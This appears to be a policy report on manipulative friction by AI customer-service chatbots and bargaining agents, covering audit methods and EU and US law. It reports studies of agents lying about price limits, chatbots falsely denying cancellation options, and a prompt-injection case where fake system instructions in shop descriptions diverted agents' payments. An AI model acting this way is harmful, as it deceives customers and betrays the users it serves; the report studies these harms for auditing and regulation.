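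Testing a chatbot with simulated customers could hide friction. If a simulated customer gives its order number, address and reason for the refund in its first message, the auditor won't see the chatbot ask for them one at a time. A simulated customer also doesn't get tired, although the auditor can tell it to give up after a certain number of deflections. That number should come from observing real people.

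*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that a service agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated users were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An auditor should therefore simulate users with several models and have real people, including people who write in different dialects, repeat some of the conversations.

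### Scoring one conversation

Suppose a customer asks an invented streaming service's chatbot to cancel her subscription. The company's terms let her do this in the chat at any time. She sends seven messages and receives seven replies:

| Reply | What the chatbot does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for the email address on the account | Needed |
| 2 | Asks why she is leaving | Deflection |
| 3 | Describes next month's new shows after she declines to give a reason | Deflection |
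| 4 | Tells her that only staff can cancel | Deflection and false statement |
| 5 | Sends a link to a general help page when she asks for a member of staff | Deflection |
| 6 | Asks her to confirm after she repeats her request | Needed |
| 7 | Reports that the subscription has ended | Success, if the account agrees |

A plain version would take three turns: the request, the email address and the confirmation. This conversation took seven, four more than necessary, and included four deflections and one false statement. If the account still shows an active subscription, the run failed and the last reply is a second false statement.

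The totals count all deflections equally, but the fourth reply is much worse than the second because a customer who believed it might stop there and keep paying. The auditor should therefore report false statements separately and note whether the simulated customer continued only because she was instructed to.

Raters could reasonably disagree about some of the replies. Many shops ask customers for their reasons once, as a courtesy, and the chatbot could have asked for hers after cancelling without requiring an extra turn. The link would have counted as progress if the help page had offered a working way to reach staff, so the auditor has to open it.

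### Errors by AI judges

Scoring thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so auditors will probably use language models as judges. These judges do better on factual questions than on questions about quality. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) reports that AI judges evaluating shopping assistants agreed well with people on whether a task had succeeded but overestimated satisfaction and helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues found a similar bias in GPT-5.1, which rated service conversations higher overall than the participants did.

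Subtle manipulation is also harder to judge than blatant content. In DarkBench, the AI judges' agreement with human raters (Cohen's kappa) was 0.90 to 0.98 for harmful generation but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) found that older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, were consistently weak at detecting patterns that undermine a user's autonomy.

Newer models have the same difficulty without special training. Jiang and colleagues asked models to distinguish replies that used a customer's situation to push an option from replies that pushed it in other ways. The best untrained models averaged 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Smaller models trained for the task reached 79 per cent from the reply alone and 83 per cent when they could also read the customer's message.

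Even the trained detectors missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable. Among exploitative replies from the nine models with public weights, they missed 15 to 29 per cent of those sent to vulnerable customers, compared with 8 to 16 per cent of those sent to the matched customers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and pressuring sentences may use nearly the same words. Detection also weakened when customers mentioned a kind of vulnerability missing from the training examples.

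AI judges can raise false alarms too. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service system in commercial use, includes a real conversation with a customer who had cancelled an order and not received his refund. He was frustrated, and the chatbot never told him the refund's status and displayed an order from the wrong merchant. A judge could easily call this obstruction, even though the order was only a suggestion for him to confirm or reject, and the saved part of the conversation ended before he had confirmed any order.

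An auditor can reduce these errors by asking narrow questions. "Did this reply ask for something the refund requires?" is easier to answer reliably than "Was this reply manipulative?" For false statements, the judge should quote the exact words so a program can check that they appear in the transcript, as the researchers did in the test of 18 service agents. People should also check a random sample by hand.

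### Incompetence or obstruction?

A chatbot may fail to process a refund because it is badly made. In another conversation in *CARE*, a customer named one merchant, but the chatbot looked up an order from a different merchant and found no refund. The customer confirmed the wrong order, and the chatbot transferred the conversation to staff without checking the right order. This looks like a mistake, although it delayed the customer as deliberate obstruction would have.

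One way to tell the difference is to compare tasks that benefit the company with tasks that cost it money. Suppose the streaming service's chatbot completes 95 per cent of requests to upgrade a subscription but only 60 per cent of requests to cancel. Cancelling may be somewhat harder, so the auditor builds a plain chatbot with no sales goal, which completes 95 per cent of upgrades and 90 per cent of cancellations:

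unexplained gap = (95 − 60) − (95 − 90) = 30 percentage points

General incompetence doesn't explain a gap that large, though the company may have spent more effort on upgrades. The direction of the errors also helps distinguish carelessness from manipulation. If a chatbot miscalculates 40 refunds and 20 are too high, the cause is probably carelessness, but if 38 are too low, the errors favour the company.

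An outside auditor can also adapt the knowledge check by having a test user pose as a prospective customer in a separate conversation and ask whether subscribers can cancel in the chat. If the chatbot consistently tells prospective customers yes but tells existing ones that only staff can cancel, a lack of information is unlikely to explain the difference.

None of this proves that the company told the chatbot to obstruct anyone. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors could still recognise exploitative replies when the chatbot had instructions to hide its sales goal, but could barely tell whether such a goal existed. Two human raters did little better, with 56 and 66 per cent accuracy on a sample of 50 replies. Training the detectors on several styles of hidden instruction helped considerably, but the company's instructions to the chatbot would be much better evidence.

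A company's response to reported errors can also help an auditor detect manipulative friction. The auditor could report errors in both upgrades and refunds, then repeat the tests a month later. If the company had fixed the upgrades but not the refunds, its decision to leave the refund errors in place would matter more than the original mistake.

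## What changes when AI agents negotiate for the company or the user?

When a company can bargain over a request, a customer can complete the request and still lose money to friction. If the company owes her $200 and she settles for $150, the refund still counts as a success in the completion rate. AI agents let a company bargain cheaply over small refunds and monthly subscriptions, for which staff time could cost more than the sum at stake. The customer may also have an agent, which, unlike her, doesn't get tired.

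### Hard bargaining and manipulative friction

A company may fairly open with a low offer, refuse to improve it, and keep its limit secret. Customers do the same when they can. Bargaining becomes manipulative friction when the company's agent obstructs terms the customer could otherwise have had. It might invent a limit, telling her it cannot pay more than $150 when it can. It might withhold an option, such as a refund that the company's terms promise. Or it might delay until she settles for less, by asking for details it already has or promising a review that nobody carries out.

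Keeping a refund limit secret is different from lying about it. A customer who hears only that the company won't offer more can still push back, but one who believes the lie that a larger refund is impossible has little reason to try.

The same distinction applies to retention offers, which companies make to customers about to leave. An offer of half price for three months is ordinary bargaining if the customer can decline it and cancel at once. If the agent makes her listen to three offers before she can cancel, the second and third are friction.

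### What deployed agents do

There is little independent evidence about agents that make retention offers or settle refunds for real customers. The commercial system in *CARE* handles refund enquiries, but its published conversations show confusion over orders rather than bargaining. No public study appears to compare the offers a deployed agent made with the offers its company had authorised.

A vendor's claims about its own agent are hard to assess without such a comparison. For example, the advertised share of cancelling customers that an agent "saves" may include people who gave up, as Amazon's measure of the Iliad process did.

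Some designs would be easier to check. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules calculate every price and a language model only writes the messages. An auditor could inspect those rules directly but would still need to check the messages, because the model could misstate the limit even though it cannot change the price.

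### Agents that bluff

In experiments, models readily mislead each other about their price limits. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a model trained to sell told a buyer "I cannot accept less than $34.99", then sold to the same buyer for $32.50.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this more systematically. Five models bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with the same model playing both buyer and seller. Each side had a private price limit, and they exchanged offers and messages for up to six rounds. In some runs, one side also knew the other's limit. A judge model rated how honest the better-informed side was about its own limit, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (complete openness). Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In another run, a seller named a minimum price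 about $1 above its real one, for a product worth at most a few dollars.

When these models negotiated, the less informed side usually got the better price because it opened with more ambitious offers and the informed side gave way. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, likewise found that models could work out what the other side wanted but rarely gained from it, and that opening offers largely determined the final terms. A low first offer could therefore cost a customer money even if her agent understands the company's position well.

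Training can make an agent a tougher negotiator and less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. It got better prices, but its honesty score fell by as much as 0.72 points, although deception was not part of the reward. One version trained as a seller pushed the average price above what the goods were worth to the buyer. A company that trained its refund agent to minimise payouts would create similar pressure, though the experiment doesn't show how larger models would respond.

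### Unequal agents

The quality of each side's agent also affects the terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents received the retail price. The buyer's agent also received its user's budget, and the seller's agent received an estimated wholesale cost. They could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

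The researchers compared weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study, on 39 negotiations that every pairing completed:

| Pairing | Change in price from strong against strong |
|---|---|
| Weaker buyer, strong seller | 1.1 to 2.1% higher |
| Strong buyer, weaker seller | 6.9 to 14.1% lower |

These percentages mostly reflect expensive homes, with an average price of about $1.4 million, and may not apply to a $40 refund. The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's. If that holds for consumer disputes, a customer who pays for a better agent may gain less than she expects, because the company's agent matters more.

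The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes *Project Deal*, a week-long Anthropic experiment in December 2025 in which 69 employees each received a $100 budget and let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more per item as a seller than the weaker Haiku and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The 186 deals totaled just over $4,000, so each difference was more than a tenth of the average price. People with the weaker agent didn't clearly notice their disadvantage, so complaints would be a poor way to detect it.

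These were colleagues trading with each other, and either side could walk away, but a customer who is owed a refund can get it only from the company that owes it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) includes monopoly among its nine test settings, and a monopoly is closer to that customer's position than an open market is.

### People and agents

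Studies of AI bargaining with people suggest that a company's agent may give good terms mainly to those who persist. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people exploited models through persistence and manipulative prompts, and models conceded where a person would have held out. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which groups of people and groups of models achieved similar total gains. The models made cautious offers that were usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

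If a company's agent improves its offer only after the third refusal, customers who accept the first offer get less for the same claim, even though the agent may seem generous because it yields easily. Agents working for users could refuse three times on every customer's behalf. *LLM Information Fiduciaries* also describes an experiment with more than 200 people, who got better outcomes when an agent negotiated for them but preferred one that only advised them and left them in control.

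A user who gives her agent access to her bank balance could lose money even if the company doesn't obstruct her. Some of Zhu and colleagues' buyer agents revealed their budgets when asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less, so their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller.

Agents may also accept an offer too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered from the agents of restaurants and contractors. Every model chose the first proposal it received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. Answering first gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage, regardless of quality. A company's refund agent could exploit the same tendency by offering store credit immediately and mentioning a cash refund only if the customer's agent asked. These models date from 2025 or earlier,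 and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

### What an auditor can measure

An auditor can start with how much the customer lost:

shortfall = best available terms − final terms

In *Magentic Marketplace*, the researchers knew the best available terms because they had created every business and price. An outside auditor can use the company's written terms, or submit the same claim from many test accounts and take the best result. If one of 50 identical claims receives $230, at least that much was available. If the agent told another account that $150 was the most it could pay for such a claim, the auditor has good evidence that the agent invented the limit.

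The spread of results across similar users matters too. An average refund of $190 might mean that everyone received $190, or that persistent people received $230 and others $150. A model's outputs vary by chance, so a spread doesn't prove targeting, but comparing matched accounts can show whether politeness, a large budget or an early concession leads to worse terms.

The auditor should also count turns and measure the loss from delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports how often the two sides agree, how many rounds they take, and how much of the possible gain they achieve before and after subtracting the loss from delay. The results must include failed negotiations. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit margin on completed sales but closed relatively few, so its margin alone overstated its success.

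### One refund from both sides

Suppose a customer pays an invented shop $200 for a coffee machine that arrives late and faulty. The shop's terms promise a full refund for faults. It has also authorised its agent to pay up to $30 for late delivery, but customers don't know this. The customer would be content with $200. Her agent opens by asking for $250, and the shop's agent makes five replies over two days:

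| What the shop's agent does | What the shop's records show | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Offers $100 in store credit without mentioning a refund | The terms promise $200 | Withheld option |
| Gives $150 as the most it can pay | The limit is $230 | Invented limit |
| Postpones the case until tomorrow for a review | No review takes place | Delay |
| Offers the $200 refund | The shop owed this from the start | Not a concession |
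| Adds $10 for lateness and declines to offer more | It could have added $30 | Hard but fair bargaining |

Her agent accepts $210, which looks like a win to her because she expected $200. The shop's records show a $20 shortfall, which came from fair bargaining. She lost no money to the first three replies, but only because her agent kept going. It sent six messages, while a plain process with one round of haggling would have needed three. If she had spent 40 minutes on the dispute herself and valued her time at $15 an hour, the effort would have cancelled out the extra $10.

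Suppose 100 customers make the same claim. Sixty hold out for $210, and forty believe the invented limit and accept $150. The shop saves $2,400 compared with paying everyone $210, and $2,000 of that is money it owed under its own terms. An auditor who examined only the first customer's result would miss the underpayments.

Her agent could also mislead the shop. Asking for $250 was fair, but claiming that she had already paid for a replacement machine would have been a lie. In the experiment with rice and soap, buyers' agents were about as misleading as sellers' agents. A shop that receives thousands of such claims has reason to check them, but it can ask for a photograph of the fault without inventing a limit.

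### Does an agent that never tires remove friction?

A user's agent can wait on hold or repeat a request without getting tired, but it can still fall for a misleading page or stop too early. *DECEPTICON* tested agents on 700 web tasks with avoidable dark patterns. On the 600 tasks that used generated websites, the patterns succeeded against agents 60 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people. Obstruction worked best, succeeding in 86 to 100 per cent of cases against agents and 44 per cent against people. Without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task.

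*SusBench* found a much smaller difference between people and agents. It added dark patterns to 55 real shopping and service websites and tested 29 people and five agents. People avoided 67.5 per cent of the patterns, and the agents avoided between 62 and 68 per cent. Obstruction was not among the nine types tested, which may partly explain why the agents did better than in *DECEPTICON*. The software around the model also affected the results. Agents that could read a page's code avoided pop-up traps at least 93 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those that saw only screenshots, because the code revealed a close button that was hard to see.

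Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested models released as recently as July 2026 in nine simulated marketplaces. Each task had exactly one best product. The researchers compared a plain marketplace with one that steered agents towards other products through sponsored listings, delayed prices, extra steps and similar methods. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6 per cent of attempts in the plain version but only 17.3 per cent in the version that steered them.

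In *CAVEAT*, friction alone had little effect. With only extra steps added, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 57 of 60 attempts, compared with 60 of 60 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sponsored listings alone reduced the number to 38. The agents could take up to 250 steps and never ran out, whereas those in *DECEPTICON* had only 15. Friction may matter much less when an agent has enough steps to get through it, but *CAVEAT* didn't test difficult cancellations or returns.

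More reasoning also helped. In the general shop with all the methods switched on, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 52 per cent of attempts with little reasoning and 90 per cent with a lot. *DECEPTICON* had found that larger models and longer reasoning often made agents more susceptible. The newer, more encouraging result depended on the size of the shop. With 2,112 products over 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol failed in all 50 attempts even with a lot of reasoning, because it stopped on the first page every time.

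The agent therefore failed because it made a poor decision about when to stop, not because of exhaustion. Li and colleagues gave it a fixed record of what the user wanted and a tool for checking whether it had searched enough. Its success rate in the large shop rose from zero to 80 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when it was given written advice to do the same things. In the smaller shop, the record and the tool made a related model take 2.6 times as long. The user or the agent's provider has to pay for that extra work, so a company can still discourage requests by making them expensive to complete.

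Agents can also persist too long. Some of the weaker buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its final price, until they ran out of rounds. A user whose agent behaves this way might miss a deadline for returning a product.

Even a very good agent would help only the people who use one. If confident customers have agents cancel for them and others don't, a company could keep its long cancellation process and lose money only on the customers who use agents.

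### Blocking the user's agent

A company can avoid dealing with a user's agent by blocking it. *SusBench* excluded websites whose CAPTCHAs stopped agents, so its results don't cover those sites, and security barriers also stopped some runs in the data broker audit. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop from a customer's account. Amazon argued that the agent concealed that it was software and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing shoppers advertisements.

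Shops have serious security reasons to be wary of agents. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can look much like a thief's program. It can also follow instructions from the wrong source. Bansal and colleagues placed text that imitated system instructions in some businesses' descriptions, and several models, including GPT-4o, often sent all their payments to those businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but a shop cannot assume that every visiting agent is as resistant. Agents also make it easy to submit false refund claims in large numbers.

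These risks don't always justify blocking agents completely. The marketplaces in *CAVEAT* copied the robot checks of real platforms, which ask for a code when a visitor sends, for example, 12 requests within ten seconds. Only about 1 per cent of attempts triggered a check, so a speed limit can slow mass automation without interrupting most ordinary tasks. A company could also send refunds only to the original payment card, which would give a thief little reason to hijack the agent.

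An auditor can test a company's claim that it blocks AI agents for security by sending the same agent to buy a subscription and then cancel it. If the company lets the agent buy but blocks it from the cancellation page, security is a weak explanation, because a hijacked agent can usually do more damage by spending a customer's money than by ending a subscription.

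## Does the law reach friction that no person designed?

Much of the law on manipulative interfaces applies to friction that results from automated optimization, because authorities don't have to prove that anyone intended it. However, some laws cover only certain services or choices, and others require more harm than an unwanted monthly payment is likely to cause. Depending on the law, an authority may need evidence of intent, evidence of an effect on users, or only proof that the interface contains a forbidden design.

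### Intent

California's privacy regulations treat a company's intent as relevant but "not determinative" in deciding whether a screen is a dark pattern. They cover screens where people agree to the use of their personal data or exercise their rights over it, such as by telling a company to stop selling it. A screen is a dark pattern if its effect is to substantially impair users' choices. A company that meant no harm can still be responsible if it knows about the effect and doesn't fix it. Deliberate ignorance may also count against it.

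This approach suits optimized friction. Even if nobody chose the longer version of a screen, someone at the company will usually notice that fewer people are opting out or that complaints have risen, and keeping the screen after that is a person's decision.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if the technique has either "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, even though the word "purposefully" suggests intent. The Act's preamble adds that nobody needs to have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, as the simulated therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

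Harm is the harder condition to meet. The technique must lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", again only if significant harm is likely. The airline customer whom models steered away from a refund because she was short of money might fit that description, but someone who is merely tired probably wouldn't.

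### Effect

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied across the EU since February 2024, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise "materially distort" or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies whether or not anyone intended that effect. However, it covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which publish material from their users, and it exempts small companies. A streaming service that offers only its own films is not a platform, so the ban does not cover it.

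Article 25 also excludes practices that the EU's privacy law or its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. The directive, adopted in 2005, governs how businesses treat consumers. Read literally, this exclusion means Article 25 would rarely apply when a consumer cancels a paid subscription. Yet the article lists making cancellation harder than signing up among the practices on which the Commission may issue guidance. The law firm Heuking (2026) considers this practice already unlawful under Article 25 and German competition law. It cites a German court that in February 2025 applied Article 25 to a ticket seller's repeated and misleading offers of insurance, although the directive also governs how businesses sell insurance to consumers.

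The 2005 directive is a more natural basis for a case about cancellation. It bans aggressive practices that are likely to impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. One factor in judging aggression is whether the trader has imposed "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" on someone who wants to end a contract. The EU has had this rule, which closely fits manipulative friction, for about twenty years, but the practice continues, partly because an authority has to argue in each case that a particular barrier is disproportionate and likely to change what consumers do.

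### Listed and required designs

An authority can avoid that argument if the law forbids a specific design. California's privacy regulations also do this, with a symmetry rule under which the path to the more private option may not be "longer or more difficult or time-consuming" than the path to the less private one. When someone opts out of the sale of their data, the count of steps runs from the click on the opt-out link until the request is complete.

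California's symmetry rule turns the asymmetry ratio into a legal test. In March 2025 the state's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because visitors to its website needed two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to accept them. It made no difference who or what had designed the screen. But the rule covers only privacy choices, so it doesn't help someone trying to cancel a subscription.

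A law can also require a particular design instead of forbidding bad ones. Since July 2022, companies that sell subscriptions online to German consumers have had to provide a cancellation button that leads directly to a confirmation page. If the button is missing, the customer can end the contract at any time without notice. Since June 2026, EU law has required a similar button for withdrawing from contracts made online, but the right to withdraw usually lasts only 14 days.

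### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which combines a general ban with a list. It would repeal the 2005 directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would also add a chapter of duties for digital markets, and breaking any of them would automatically count as an unfair practice.

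Under the general ban in Article 10, traders may not design or run an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. The word "likely" means that an authority wouldn't need to prove that the interface had misled anyone.

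Annex I lists the practices that would be unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, counts 62 of them, including ten dark patterns. The dark patterns include presenting a refusal as the wrong choice and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. Bergmann (2026), in *EU plant Digital Fairness Act*, adds false scarcity, pre-ticked extra purchases and pop-ups that keep returning.

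*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes two entries that are closer to friction: repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and "deliberately complicated refusal mechanisms". If the final text covers only refusal mechanisms that are deliberately complicated, intent will matter again for one of the designs an algorithm is most likely to produce.

The Commission could add dark patterns to the list of banned practices, or modify those already on it, by a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers in the law. Until now only Parliament and the Council could change the list. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the change but want the power to cover all 62 practices, since traders also invent new tricks offline. The EU treaties reserve the essential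 elements of a law for the legislature, so companies may argue that the Commission cannot add an outright ban alone.

Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter. For example, it should cover a company that provides the controls the law requires but buries them in a menu, even if that menu isn't on any list.

The proposal would also ban unwanted automatic renewals and make digital contracts easier to cancel, according to epd medien's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Free trials could no longer turn silently into paid subscriptions. Newspapers and streaming services that rely on forgotten subscriptions could lose considerable revenue; Einav and colleagues estimated that inertia roughly doubled revenue at the services they studied.

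In large cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. National authorities would keep their own powers, with maximum fines of at least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries affected. The rules would cover traders of any size, wherever they are based, if they target consumers in the EU, and authorities would consider a trader's size only when setting the penalty.

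None of this is law yet. Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and both can amend the text. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expected that the regulation could enter into force by late 2027, which would make late 2028 a realistic starting date for the rules.

### Is it too much or too little?

Consumer groups support the proposal mainly because it would make clear which practices are banned. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the head of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, complains of "a maze of complex cancellation processes" and calls for explicit prohibitions. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of consumers' time. That is about €30 for each person in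 the EU, but the forecast comes from the institution that wants the law.

Technology companies argued during the 2025 consultation that existing EU law already deals with these harms, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025). They have a point about the legal text, because the 2005 directive covers obstructive cancellation. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights network EDRi, agrees that existing law often bans deceptive design, but she says that requiring regulators to prove unfairness through complex assessments hasn't stopped it from spreading. German press publishers instead object that the plans are a "dangerous restriction" of their business models.

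Other critics think the proposal is too weak. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that one accused the Commission of choosing "to bow to the tech bros". Domínguez de Olazábal's main complaint is about Article 17, which would generally require companies to provide an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. She fears a repeat of cookie notices, where companies turned a legal safeguard into another obstacle and people blamed the law.

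The German legal and media researchers Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Digitalregeln*, they expect the law to help consumers and fair competitors if authorities enforce it consistently.

### Chatbots and agents

A company's chatbot would probably count as part of its online interface, so the general ban in Article 10 should apply to a support bot that deflects cancellation requests. A bot that falsely tells a customer she cannot cancel in the chat is already a problem under the 2005 directive, which bans misleading statements whether a person or a program makes them.

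Companion chatbots are a harder case because users who stay in a conversation may not buy anything. The proposal would help by making clear that continuing to use a service can be a commercial decision. A chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave could then count as distorting that decision, even if she never pays. Article 17 also covers certain interactions with AI that encourage compulsive use, but an off switch is a limited remedy for someone who has grown attached to a chatbot.

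Articles 26 and 27 deal with AI agents that make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 26 as the most consequential provision for businesses that build or use AI. When a consumer first uses such an agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, some (such as those above a price she sets), or none, and she could change her choice at any time. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask her to confirm, whatever she chose before. Article 27 would relax some duties to provide information when both sides use automated systems.

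The extra confirmation is protective friction that the law would create. It would slow an agent that earns commissions but let one funded by subscriptions act alone, which gives companies a reason to avoid conflicts of interest. But if nearly every proposal involves a commission, people may learn to confirm without reading, as many do with cookie notices.

Article 26 applies to businesses that provide agents to consumers. It doesn't cover a shop's own refund agent that bargains with a customer, unless that agent also makes contracts on her behalf. Article 13 restricts personalised pricing, which could include a retention discount. The restriction applies only if pricing based on a customer's profile is likely to cause harm and the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that she is a minor or vulnerable. Companies would have no duty to collect more data to find out. An algorithm that offers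 worse terms to people who give up easily, without labelling them as vulnerable, might therefore fall outside Article 13, though not necessarily outside Article 10.

American courts are also still working out whom an agent represents. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court held that under the federal computer crime statute, the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems.

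### State laws in the United States

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

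SB 243's break reminder makes leaving a little easier, but the law doesn't ban replies that press a user to stay. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. It might have covered the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say. The law also excludes chatbots that companies use only for customer service, so it doesn't apply to one that obstructs refunds.

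Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has required some companies that sell generative AI by subscription to disclose important terms before a customer buys or renews, and to get the customer's written confirmation. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) reports that the terms include usage limits and whether the company can later remove features or reduce their quality. The state's attorney general can enforce these requirements. The requirements should reduce accidental sign-ups and prompt some customers to reconsider at renewal, but disclosing the terms doesn't shorten a cancellation process.

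### One algorithm under each law

Consider again the invented streaming service whose algorithm gives its long cancellation flow only to the fifth of members who tire easily, which cuts their completion rate from 92 to 30 per cent. Suppose all its members live where the law in question applies:

| Law | What an authority would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy regulations | Impaired choice or unequal paths | Not covered, because cancelling is not a privacy choice |
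| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Manipulation or a distorted decision | Not covered, because the service is not a platform |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative technique, a changed decision and significant harm | Probably fails on harm |
| 2005 directive | A disproportionate barrier likely to change consumers' decisions | Could succeed |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10, if adopted | Likely manipulation or distortion, or a listed design | Stronger case |
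| SB 243 and SB 5 | A breach of their chatbot or disclosure rules | Not covered |

In the United States, the FTC could also rely on ROSCA, which doesn't require proof of intent.

Under the AI Act, an algorithm that learns from customers' behaviour would probably count as an AI system. But a member who pays for four unwanted months at $15 loses $60, which is hard to call significant harm. The preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, and the ban also refers to harm to groups. It is unclear whether many small losses to different people would together count as significant harm.

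Under the 2005 directive, the result could depend on which consumer the court considers. The company would argue that the average consumer can manage the long flow, and its data would support this, since 90 per cent of persistent members finish it. An authority could reply that the directive refers to the average consumer whom a practice "reaches". The long flow reaches only the members who tire easily, and most of them don't finish it. The authority's reading seems better, because otherwise a company could make an obstacle lawful by showing it only to people who can't overcome it.

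The authority might also argue that these members are vulnerable, but this could be difficult under the proposed Digital Fairness Act. Its definition includes age, disability, credulity and any "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A court may not consider being tired on a Tuesday evening grave enough, even though the algorithm can profit from it. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, and argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how people respond to commercial pressure.

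The case would be simpler if the design were on the list. If the long flow repeats an offer that the member has already declined, it may match the entry on repeated attempts to reverse a decision. The authority would then need only a recording of the flow, and the company couldn't defend the flow by claiming that most members get through it.

### Lists or general standards?

A list is most useful against designs that many companies share. Companies know what to remove, software can search for it, and an authority with few staff can bring many similar cases. But an algorithm can quickly move to the next most profitable design. The long flow earns the streaming service $3.30 per cancellation attempt, compared with $1.20 for the short one. Suppose a new rule bans the long flow, but the company has an unlisted variant that earns $3.10. The algorithm would switch after a few hundred attempts,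 and the company would keep 90 per cent of the extra revenue. The Commission's power to extend the list would help, but preparing a delegated act takes months, and Parliament and the Council then normally have at least two more months to object.

A general standard covers the new variant immediately but leaves companies less certain about what they may do. Economists writing on Mondaq argue that authorities should judge cancellation practices by their overall effect on consumers, because a design may serve real needs of both the company and its customers. Judging each flow this way is fairer to the company, but it brings back the slow, case-by-case arguments that the list is supposed to avoid.

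Some advocates would apply the general standard to how a company runs its business as well as to the screens it produces. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asks for "fairness by design and by default" as part of the professional care that traders owe consumers. DSA Observatory (2026) proposes treating the exploitation of digital vulnerability as a failure of that care. Under such a duty, an authority could object to a revenue target that doesn't account for members' lost time, regardless of which flow the algorithm is using. But it would have to decide what a careful company does, with little agreed practice to guide it.

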